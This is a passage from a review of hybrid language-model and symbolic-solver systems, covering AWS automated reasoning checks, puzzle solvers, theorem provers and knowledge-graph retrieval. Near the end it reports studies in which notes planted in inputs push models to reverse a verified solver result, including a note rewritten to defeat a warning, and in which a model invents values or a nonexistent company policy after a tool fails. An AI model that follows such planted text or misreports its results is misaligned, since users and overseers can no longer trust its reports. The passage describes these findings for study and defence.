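1 − (faulty answers labelled "valid" / all answers checked)
```

The test drew on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. It used 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones, most of which were made by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or changing a "yes" to a "no". The faulty group also includes the 14 unanswerable questions. The service extracted the rules automatically, and nobody corrected them. It checked every answer three times, which gave 1,131 checks of correct answers and 558 of faulty ones.

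An and colleagues compared the service with LINC, Logic-LM, language models that judged each answer directly, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several responses from a model. In the table, precision is the share of approved answers that were correct.

| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Faulty answers approved, of 558 | Soundness (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
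| AWS service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0 | 86.4 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 |

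At its strictest setting, the AWS service confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers and gave the rest other verdicts. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were of faulty answers, or about one in 18. The 99.4% soundness figure looks much better because those 10 errors are measured against all 1,689 checks, including the many in which the service approved nothing, so a checker that never approved any answer would have a soundness of 100%.

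An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score well on their measure by approving few answers, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose the measure because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how often a wrong answer will be approved. Precision is more useful to someone reading a single approved answer.

Precision depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and a third of the answers in this test were faulty. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct, and the service approved correct and faulty answers at the same rates as in this test, about one approved answer in 160 would be faulty, compared with one in 20 without the check. But the service would approve only about 14% of all answers. An and colleagues also point out that real chatbot errors may be harder or easier to catch than artificial ones.

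Language models used as judges perform closer to the service than the headline result suggests. With a single translation, the service approved slightly fewer faulty answers than the three-vote judge, but also fewer correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning had nearly the same precision as the strictest version of the service and approved more than three times as many correct answers, but it also approved 49 faulty ones, compared with the service's 10. Stronger models have appeared since, so a new test might narrow that gap. A judge still cannot supply the rules that prove its verdict, and a company may need those rules for an audit.

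Correcting the rules by hand helps. On the Ryanair policy, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones before the corrections. Afterwards, it approved 20 correct answers and no faulty ones. However, only about a third of these tests were new, because the people making the corrections had already used the others. With so few faulty answers in the test, the share that the service wrongly approves could still be around 15%.

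AWS began advertising a figure of 99% in August 2025, before the paper appeared, with the launch post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in a shorter notice that month, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and used almost the same words in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

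None of the three announcements names a test or defines accuracy, and "up to" allows for much lower results. Read literally, the claim refers to the share of correct responses that the service detects, which was 14.9% in the paper's main test. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of answers that the service correctly classified as valid or not, was 42.4%. AWS may have meant something like soundness, but a customer could easily take the claim to mean that the service is right about 99 answers in 100.

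### What the service does not check

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that match the policy's variables. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may label the statement "valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, so the customer's software needs to check both that list and the verdict.

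The check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. With some ways of calling the service, developers have to tag the text that needs checking. If the tags are missing, the request still succeeds, but the service checks nothing. AWS advises developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.

The service works only in American English, according to AWS, and it needs the complete answer before it can start, so a chatbot can't display its reply word by word. An and colleagues report that each check delays the answer by 5 to 15 seconds on average, although AWS writes in a guide for startups that the rewriting loop takes "milliseconds". Every rewritten answer needs another check, and AWS charges for each one.

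Long inputs, policies with many variables, and arithmetic with exponents or irrational numbers can lead to a "too complex" verdict. Source documents can have at most 50,000 characters, but customers can split a longer one and merge the resulting rules. Tables, cross-references, and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help.

### Checking answers against an ontology

A company that already has an ontology could check answers against it instead of extracting rules from a document. Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024) propose a loop for this in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*. A program asks the language model for a short answer, translates the answer into the ontology's language and adds it to the knowledge base. A reasoner then tests whether the knowledge base is still consistent.

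If it isn't, the program finds a minimal inconsistent set, which is a group of statements that contradict each other but would stop doing so if any one of them were missing. Suppose the model has written that Lee is an employee. The set would be:

```
Employee(Lee)                          from the model's answer
Contractor(Lee)                        from the staff records
∀x ( Contractor(x) → ¬Employee(x) )    from the ontology
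```

The set leaves out everything about Dana, Omar and months of service, since none of it contributes to the conflict. The program turns the conflict into English and sends it back to the model as an objection, such as "But Lee is a contractor, and contractors are not employees." It might also suggest a repair by weakening the claim until the conflict disappears, for example to "Lee works for the company."

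Monti and colleagues described this as a preliminary roadmap and did not build it. They worried that a language model might not process the objection correctly, because models in 2024 handled negation badly. The revision tests on the AWS service, which uses a similar loop, suggest that this problem is no longer the main obstacle.

A consistency test also lets through every claim that the ontology does not contradict, such as "Lee is entitled to leave". To catch such unsupported claims, the reasoner would also have to test for entailment, as the AWS service does.

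A consistency test can catch only what the ontology rules out. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses the HermiT reasoner to look for contradictions in an AI agent's ontology. HermiT can reject an ontology in which restaurants are a kind of city, if the ontology defines the two classes as mutually exclusive. It can also reject one that requires a trip to last at least one day but allows it to last zero days.

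*From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) describes two checks on definitions that language models wrote for two biomedical ontologies. The first tested whether every term in a definition existed in the ontology, and the second used a reasoner to look for contradictions. The reasoner found no contradictions in the Disease Ontology, which fits the fact that very few of that ontology's terms have strong constraints. In Uberon, an anatomy ontology, sending contradictions back to the model for repair reduced them in some settings, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of the check for nonexistent terms.

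### Rules as instructions in finance

Some systems formalize the rules but leave out the solver. One is *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), which two AWS researchers built to answer questions about companies' financial filings. They used AWS's extraction method to produce more than 80 rules about accounting, securities regulation and arithmetic. One rule defines a company's current ratio as its current assets divided by its current liabilities.

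VERAFI puts these rules in the prompt of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructs the agent to check its calculations against them. The agent can also use a calculator, run Python programs and search the web. No solver tests the finished answer, so the rules guide the agent but are not enforced.

On questions about four companies, searching the filings and passing the results to the language model gave 52.4% factually correct answers. Giving the agent its tools raised this to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, scored the answers. The published success rates for the search step are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of 21 questions or a small multiple of that. If there were 21, the rules added about one correct answer, which could easily be chance.

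An and colleagues similarly gave a language-model judge the extracted rules instead of the source document. Its soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while the share of correct answers it approved fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. The rules made the judge a little more cautious, but it could still ignore or misapply them. VERAFI's agent can also ignore or misapply its rules. If it reports a current ratio that doesn't match the assets and liabilities in the same answer, no program catches the contradiction.

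## On which problems does a symbolic engine improve accuracy?

A solver helps most on problems that need a long search and state all their rules. It can lower accuracy when the answer depends on rules that the text leaves out. In a December 2025 study, He and Wang found both effects with GPT-4o. They had it either answer problems from five test sets with a chain of thought or translate them into Prolog or Python for a solver. On logic puzzles, the solver raised accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. On science questions that require combining several facts, the Prolog programs scored 27.4%, compared with 81.8% for a chain of thought.

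GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can solve most of the same puzzles unaided. The study is therefore better evidence about which problems suit a solver than about how much a solver improves accuracy today.

### Puzzles that need a long search

The logic puzzles came from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 "zebra puzzles". Each describes a row of houses and gives clues about who lives where. He and Wang put a small one in their prompt as an example. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from the left. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). Slightly reworded, the clues are:

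```
1. The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow.
2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red.
4. Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
5. Eric eats spaghetti.
```

Clues 2 and 5 imply that Eric likes yellow. By clue 4, Peter lives directly to Eric's left, so Eric is in house 2 or 3. No single clue determines which, so the next step is to try house 2. The person who likes red would then be in house 1 or 3, with Eric as their only neighbour. By clue 3, Eric would have to eat pizza, but he eats spaghetti. Eric must therefore be in house 3, which puts Peter in house 2 with grilled cheese and red, and Arnold in house 1 with pizza and white.

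A constraint solver searches in the same way, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* features has (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, where *N*! is the number of ways to put *N* things in order. The example has (3!)³, or 216.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved at each of five puzzle sizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the ZebraLogic leaderboard at the time, used a chain of thought. GPT-4o wrote Python programs for a constraint solver.

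| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | GPT-4o with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10 | 75 |
| 5 × 5 | about 25 billion | 0 | 42.5 |
| 6 × 6 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 12.5 |

With a chain of thought, the models tended to deduce each fact directly instead of guessing and backtracking. They also wrote steps that did not follow from the clues, and sometimes drew only one of several possible conclusions. Even CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, solved 35.2% of all the puzzles with the Python solver, slightly more than the 33.4% Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved without a solver.

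Much of GPT-4o's gain depended on the worked example in the prompt. Without it, the Python programs solved 38.1% of the puzzles and the Prolog programs 28.9%, hardly more than a chain of thought. GPT-4o often wrote a program that worked through the puzzle step by step, so it still did part of the reasoning itself and could skip steps. The example showed it how to turn each clue into one constraint and leave the rest to the solver.

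Accuracy with the solver also fell as the puzzles grew. Larger puzzles have more clues, and one mistranslated clue can make the answer wrong. If a model translates each clue correctly 98% of the time, it will get all the clues right in 82% of puzzles with ten clues, but in only 60% of puzzles with 25.

The engine can also limit accuracy. On puzzles with five houses, GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved 75% of those with three features but none of those with four. Both sizes need almost the same translation into Prolog, so the drop suggests that the search ran out of time.

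A better-designed interface removes most of these errors. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, give the language model a ready-made function for each type of clue. For clue 4, the model only has to call the function for "directly left of" with the names "Peter" and "spaghetti". The function then lists the ways in which the clue could be true:

```
Peter in house 1, spaghetti in house 2
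Peter in house 2, spaghetti in house 3
```

The solver must choose exactly one option for every clue and fill every place in the table exactly once, without putting the same name, lunch or colour in two houses. This is called an exact cover problem. If the solver finds no arrangement, or more than one, the system prompts the language model to revise its function calls.

This system solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles when it used Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion weights. It solved 96.5% of the puzzles with more than ten billion possible arrangements, on which He and Wang's programs had mostly failed. Revision didn't change the number of puzzles Devstral solved, because its function calls were nearly always right the first time. But revision raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from 69.4% to 84.7%.

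### When adding a solver lowers the score

A weak translation can cancel the advantage of using a solver, even on puzzles that suit the solver. Ali and colleagues ran the 2023 pipeline Logic-LM with small recent models. On its own, Qwen3-8B solved 47.4% of 700 ZebraLogic puzzles, but with Logic-LM it solved 22.9%. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, its score fell from 56.0% to 8.6%.

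Skaisgiris and colleagues got mixed results when they adapted Logic-LM to zebra puzzles and tested it with two versions of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Logic-LM raised the score of the version trained to follow instructions from 70.9% to 83.0%, but it lowered the score of the version that can switch between direct answers and extended reasoning from 54.2% to 31.1%. Both versions scored above 92% with the exact-cover functions. Both could therefore identify what the clues meant, but the second version could not reliably express it in Logic-LM's format.

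Errors can also occur after the solver has finished. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes two small language models that work together, one of which writes constraints for Z3. In a version where they communicated through text, the other model miscopied Z3's correct table into its answer on 91 of the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles in one run and 66 in another. A program that printed the solver's table directly would have avoided these errors.

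### Questions with unstated rules

The science questions in He and Wang's study came from EntailmentBank. To answer one, the model has to combine known facts into intermediate conclusions until it reaches the final one. These questions need little search, but like the problem about Harry and *Walden*, they omit much of what a solver needs.

The parental-leave handbook would cause the same problem if Dana's record showed a 40-hour week and a start date instead of "full-time" and "14 months' service". A reader could infer both facts, but somebody would have to give Prolog a rule that 40 hours counts as full-time and another for calculating service from dates. Without these rules, Prolog would fail to prove that Dana is entitled to leave, even if every sentence in the record had been translated correctly.

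A language model fills such gaps without being told to, which gives chain of thought an advantage on these questions. Complex sentences are also harder to translate into the solver's language. He and Wang give the example of a sentence stating that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls when plants absorb it. The translation has to connect an event with a change in a quantity, which is harder to express in Prolog than "Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater".

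The disadvantage is probably smaller than the measured difference of 54 percentage points. GPT-4o had no worked example for EntailmentBank, and the lack of one had also greatly reduced its scores on the zebra puzzles. An example might have prompted it to write out more of the missing rules, but no example could cover all of them, because each question relies on different background knowledge.

A symbolic engine can improve accuracy on word problems that involve large numbers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4o scored 94.6% with a chain of thought and 87.7% when it wrote Python without an example. GSM-Hard replaces a number in each of these problems with a larger one of up to seven digits. On this set, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with a chain of thought and 78.0% when it was given an example and wrote Prolog. The stories and unstated rules are the same in both sets, so Prolog's advantage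 on GSM-Hard came from exact calculation. An ordinary calculator would provide much of the same benefit.

### Proofs that stop too early

On many deduction problems, language models seldom reach the opposite of the right conclusion. More often, they stop before reaching any conclusion and answer "uncertain". Canoğlu and Qara illustrate this with a machine-generated problem about a person called Bob. It includes these facts and rules:

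```
Bob is cold.                   Bob is red.
Cold people are smart.         Smart people are furry.
Furry, red people are big.     Big people are kind.
People who are kind and big are not green.
```

The question is whether Bob is green. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, worked out that Bob is smart but then stopped and answered "uncertain", on the grounds that nothing connected Bob with being green. Four more steps would have shown that Bob is furry, big, kind and therefore not green.

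In Canoğlu and Qara's system, Prover9 checks each step of the model's proof. If the verdict was "uncertain", Prover9 also tries to finish the proof itself. In Bob's case, it proved that Bob is not green, which follows from the premises alone.

They tested the system with five models in November 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Three of the test sets, FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, were already in use in 2023. The fourth, ProverQA, has stories written by a language model, with an average of 18 premises, and questions that need six to nine steps of reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models. "Whole translation" means the system translated the entire problem at once and gave it to Prover9.

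| Test | Questions | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Whole translation | Canoğlu and Qara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 182 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 210 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 225 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 200 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On FOLIO and ProverQA, the system's average lead over every other method was statistically significant. All five models scored higher with the system than with Logic-LM on both tests, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was significant only for GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO. On ProofWriter, whose short, regular sentences are easy to formalize, translating the whole problem worked just as well.

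Ablations, which remove or change one part of a system, show that most of the gain came from having a theorem prover retry the "uncertain" cases. Averaged over the four test sets, the models' own verdicts were right 83.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.3% when Prover9 retried those cases using only the original premises, and to 91.0% when it also used the steps that had passed its check. Adding the checked steps helped more than average on FOLIO and ProverQA.

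Adding every proposed step, including those that failed the check, lowered accuracy to 88.8%. That is worse than using no steps, because a false step lets the prover reach conclusions that the original premises do not support.

The prover corrected 326 answers, made 19 correct answers wrong, and changed 33 wrong "uncertain" answers to other wrong answers. Most of its mistakes came from translations that contradicted themselves.

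Canoğlu and Qara also tried letting the prover overrule the models' answers of "true" and "false". It overturned only 13 of 2,500 such answers, and seven of those 13 had been correct. The prover helped almost entirely in cases where these models had not given a definite answer.

Most of the five models are small, fast versions, and Grok 4.3 ran with low reasoning effort. A stronger model that completes more proofs by itself would leave fewer "uncertain" answers for the prover to fix. FOLIO itself may also limit the scores. With the prover's help, all five models scored between 87.4% and 89.0% on it, and Canoğlu and Qara believe that the official answer to one question they examined closely is wrong.

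### What do the strongest models still gain?

On standard zebra puzzles, models without a solver have closed most of the gap with those that use one. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, solved 91.7% of ZebraLogic without a solver at high reasoning effort. This was the top score on the official leaderboard when Skaisgiris and colleagues checked it in June 2026. With a solver, GPT-4o scored 20 points lower and Devstral about six points higher. The leaderboard leaves out the newest models, which probably do better.

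Reasoning models have closed the gap partly by carrying out the search themselves. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a problem with 12 true-or-false variables and 52 conditions. GPT-5 and o3 solved it by writing out DPLL, a standard search procedure used by solvers. They chose a value for a variable, worked out the consequences and continued until all the conditions held. o3 used 4,215 tokens. On a problem this small, the model can keep the whole state of the search in its chain of thought.

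Results on SATBench, the puzzles on which Sun and Meel trained small models to call solvers, support the same conclusion. In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.0%, just behind Claude Sonnet 5. Sun and Meel list both as base models and ran them with high reasoning effort. Their own trained model beat Claude Sonnet 5 by only about four points, but because these are different models, the gap does not measure how much Claude Sonnet 5 would gain from a solver. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, scored only 56.0%.

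Language models have also become better at writing proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 was almost perfect even on the longer problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did fairly well. Earlier models such as GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest ones. The step-by-step deductions that chain of thought failed at in 2023 are therefore a much weaker reason to add a theorem prover today.

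Models still do clearly better with tools on harder search problems. *MathConstraint* (2026) contains 329 automatically generated problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and selections. It gives the most direct comparison because the same strong models attempted the same problems with and without tools. The tools were a Python environment where the models could run Z3, other solvers or their own programs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in May 2026.

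| Language model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 52.0 |

The model that did worst without tools gained the most, and the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 shrank from 48 points to about 10. *MathConstraint* explains this by treating tools and long reasoning as partial substitutes, because a model can either work through many possibilities in its chain of thought or write a program to do it.

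The programs often did not use a symbolic solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of its Python calls for brute-force loops, which try one possibility after another, while Grok 4.20 used the symbolic solver Z3 in 44% of its calls. Some of the gain in the table therefore comes from ordinary computation, and how strongly the gain supports hybrids depends on whether a Python interpreter counts as a symbolic engine.

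Solvers help even more on very large puzzles, at least with mid-sized open models. Skaisgiris and colleagues built the ZebraExtreme puzzles, which have up to eight houses and ten features, allowing about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. With the exact-cover solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them. Without a solver, it reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before answering, and no other model tested solved more than 1.25%.

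These output limits matter when interpreting the scores. On the original ZebraLogic puzzles, the models could write only 4,096 tokens, and a Qwen3 model trained for long reasoning solved none of the largest puzzles, even with the exact-cover solver. On ZebraExtreme, where it could write more, the same model solved 73.3% of the easier group, even though all of those puzzles were larger than the ones in ZebraLogic. A low score without a solver may therefore mean that the model ran out of tokens, and a frontier model with a much higher limit might do considerably better.

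Other puzzle tests also leave room for improvement. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved only 42% of puzzles with four houses, five features and five irrelevant clues. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27.0% of 300 puzzles when it had to answer directly. Both scores are far below the scores of over 90% on the standard tests, but neither measures how much a solver would have helped.

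The kind of puzzle matters as well as its size. Sun and Meel also tested their trained 9-billion-weight model on Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of puzzle. With solvers, the model beat both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on code-breaking puzzles and on a group that included zebra puzzles and Knights and Knaves. It did worse than both on grid puzzles such as Sudoku and on sequential puzzles such as sliding tiles. Sudoku is easy to express as constraints, so the model probably did poorly on grid puzzles more because it is small and has difficulty writing programs for unfamiliar puzzles than because the solvers are weak.

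### Models that find proofs and programs that check them

In computer-checked mathematics, the language model searches for a proof and writes it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Models now find proofs of research-level theorems this way. Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, reliable program can check the work of a large, unreliable one. A wrong idea wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can read that one statement instead of hundreds of steps. Constraint solvers contribute less to this kind of work. When Sun and Meel trained a 9-billion-weight model with solvers, its average score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%.

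### Tests that supply every premise

Almost all of these tests put everything the model needs in the prompt. A zebra puzzle contains all its clues, and a ProofWriter problem contains all its facts and rules. A company's assistant first has to find the relevant rules, perhaps among the 1,467 that An and colleagues extracted from a single document, and match them with the right employee's record. A system could score 100% on ZebraLogic and still be unable to do either. The scores also don't measure how often a model makes false statements from memory, because the puzzles don't require it to recall facts about the world.

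The puzzles' regular wording also makes translation easier. *The Bicameral Model* reports that models trained on zebra puzzles, but not on clues presented in ZebraLogic's style, solved 81.1% of new puzzles like those in their training and only 10.3% of ZebraLogic. Both sets used the same kind of logic and Z3 had not changed, so the drop came from the models' difficulty in translating an unfamiliar presentation. Employees' questions vary far more than the clues in any of these sets.

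Zebra puzzles are also guaranteed to have exactly one solution. Skaisgiris and colleagues' check relies on this, much as Ni and colleagues' check relies on an exam question having one right answer. The handbook doesn't settle Lee's case, so the language model could pass such a check only by adding a rule that isn't in the handbook.

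## Do these systems hallucinate less?

These systems usually hallucinate less, but how much less depends on which errors are counted. A knowledge base tends to reduce invented facts, and an inference engine removes faulty reasoning from the steps it carries out. Neither stops the language model from misreporting what the engine returned.

Replies about parental leave can be false in different ways. "Dana has 9 months' service" misstates a fact, because Dana has 14. "Lee has 20 months' service, so Lee is entitled to leave" draws an invalid inference from a true premise. "The system confirmed that Lee is not entitled" misreports the engine's result if the engine returned "unknown".

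| Arrangement | False fact | Invalid inference | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver works from premises in the user's message | Not prevented, because the solver accepts every premise | Prevented | Possible if a language model words the result |
| A program prints the result of a query to a knowledge base | Prevented, unless a stored entry is false | Prevented | Prevented |
| The language model receives stored facts in its prompt | Less likely | Not prevented | Possible, because the model may misstate the facts |
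| A solver checks the finished answer against stored rules | Caught if the rules contradict it | Wrong conclusions caught | Caught only if the rules cover the statement |

All of these protections depend on a correct translation.

### Invented facts

Few studies measure hallucination directly. Wagner and colleagues reviewed nine systems built to reduce it, but most of the tests measured accuracy, which is the same whether a system says "I don't know" or gives a false answer.

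In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Tencent measured hallucination on questions that advertisers had asked the company. Each model answered the questions once with passages from an ordinary text search and once with material found through a knowledge graph. A program had extracted the graph from the company's most frequently used documents. Human experts counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything made up or unsupported. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers.

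| Language model | Plain text retrieval | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to keep to the evidence | 0.17 | 0.13 |

These counts assume that the experts judged answers to all 3,000 questions in the dataset. Adding the graph cut GPT-5.2's hallucinated answers from 17 to 7. For the specially trained Qwen model, the number fell only from 5 to 4, which could easily be chance. Its training had rewarded faithful answers and working web links, among other things. With plain text retrieval, the untrained model hallucinated in 35 answers and the trained one in 5. Adding the graph to the untrained model reduced its count only to 18. A company that can train its own model might therefore gain more from training than from building a graph.

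The graph in this study helped to find relevant material, but no inference engine derived anything from it. Organizing text without a graph may help almost as much. *AGRAG* (2025) reports that, on a dataset called WOS, 9.96% of predictions were hallucinated with plain text retrieval, 7.40% with RAPTOR, which arranges the text in a tree, and 6.90% with GraphRAG, a widely used method that has a language model build a graph from documents.

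Graph retrieval can also make answers less accurate. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites an experiment in which GraphRAG was 13.4% less accurate than plain text retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

These systems are particularly vulnerable to errors in their source documents. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with documents containing false facts. Without any documents, the model answered 96% of the questions correctly from memory. It answered 71% correctly when given the false documents as plain text, but at most 35% when given a graph built from them. When the prompt told it to use only the graph, it got none right. The graph probably removed context that would have made the errors easier to notice.

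The graph did help in the test where answers required several reliable documents. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 82% to 88% and the older GPT-3.5's from 55% to 87%.

Language models also tend to trust other sources they consult. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with false results from web search, a program and another language model. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each source, and 68% of those from web search. They often did so even when they had answered correctly without the tool. A false entry in a knowledge base would probably reach users in the same way.

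### Wrong answers from correct facts

Correct facts do not guarantee a correct answer if the language model still has to choose among them. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gave Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, part of a knowledge graph for each question. The model could answer only with entities from that part or with "unknown". This kept it from inventing an entity, but it could still choose the wrong one, such as Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

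The table shows percentages of all the entries in a system's answers. WebQSP contains real search questions, ComplexWebQuestions adds conditions to such questions, and PUGG is in Polish.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 47.9 | 46.2 | 5.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 21.7 | 55.1 | 23.1 |
| PUGG | 24.9 | 62.9 | 12.2 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because each wrong name in a long list counts as a separate error. When each answer was scored as a whole, 43% to 51% were exactly right. Sawczyn and colleagues explain that the model may answer from memory instead of the graph, or misinterpret the relations. Sometimes the part of the graph it received did not contain the answer.

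They then trained a small neural network to recognize wrong entries and gave its feedback to the model. This raised the share of exactly right answers to between 60% and 69%, with most of the gain in the first round. Llama 4 Scout was poor at evaluating its own answers and did worse than random guessing on WebQSP. This supports Suchanek and Holzenberger's advice to check answers outside the model, although the small network also makes mistakes.

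Having the model write a query instead avoids this kind of selection, but the query has to be right. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) compared five models on 150 questions about medicine and the brain. Each model answered once from memory and once by querying a graph. On the 70 questions that required connecting several facts, querying raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 80% to 88%, but Llama 3 scored 55% both ways and Qwen scored 54% both ways. Over the whole test, 87% of Llama 3's queries were valid, but only 72% returned the right result.

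The paper concludes that the graphs reduced hallucination in all five models, but it gives hallucination rates only for answers from memory. These ranged from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text. The conclusion is also hard to interpret because the paper counts a claim as hallucinated if it is missing from the graph. This definition would include true claims that the graph lacks and exclude wrong answers copied from it.

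### The narration gap

A language model can misreport a solver's correct result to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, a June 2026 study by Zunchen Huang and Songgaojun Deng, divides the process into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. A solver can support its verdict with a certificate that a separate program can check. For example, if the verdict is "satisfiable", the certificate can be a set of values that makes the formula true. No certificate covers the language model's account of the result, and Huang and Deng call this unprotected step the narration gap.

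To study it separately, they made sure every verdict was correct. They generated formulas with eight or ten true-or-false variables, had Z3 decide whether each had a solution, and checked each verdict independently. A program could confirm that a ten-variable formula had no solution by trying all 1,024 combinations.

As in the proof about Dana, "unsat" meant that the claim held and "sat" meant that it did not. The language model received the question, the formula, the verified verdict and an explanation of what each verdict meant. It had to explain the result, then end with one line repeating the verdict and another giving the conclusion.

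When five open models with 8 to 20 billion weights did this with a neutral prompt, only 4 of their 240 conclusions were wrong, all from Llama 3.1. Huang and Deng then added text that asserted the opposite conclusion, either inside the formula or in a note beside the result. With this text added, the models gave the wrong conclusion in 61% of 480 runs. The rate was 91% for gpt-oss-20b and 28% for Qwen 2.5. In the handbook system, anyone who can edit a comment field in Lee's staff record could plant such a note.

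A misleading note claiming that the team had already confirmed the opposite conclusion succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as a direct command hidden in the formula.

In 57% of the wrong reports, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly but reversed the conclusion. For Dana, such a report might read "The solver returned unsat, so Dana is not entitled to leave." A monitoring program that checked only the verdict would miss this error.

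An employee could cause a similar error by accident. In another test, the user claimed to have worked through the problem by hand and reached the opposite answer. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time, Qwen 23% and Gemma 3 17%, while gpt-oss never did.

Huang and Deng warned the model in the prompt that the formula and notes were untrusted and that only the verdict was authoritative. This cut the share of wrong conclusions from 61% to 14%. When they rewrote the misleading note to dismiss the warning, the share rose to 43%.

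The only complete solution was to have an ordinary program state the conclusion. In Dana's case, the program would print "Dana is entitled to leave" whenever the verified verdict was "unsat". Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can work out the right conclusion from the verdict, in which case it could print that conclusion itself.

Huang and Deng tested only small models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading chatbots. The solution works with any model because the model no longer writes the conclusion. The model may still write an explanation, however, and that explanation can contain hallucinations.

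### When a tool returns nothing useful

Models also misreport results when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for bank balances, stock levels and similar records. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, it stated a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering, such as a nonexistent company policy.

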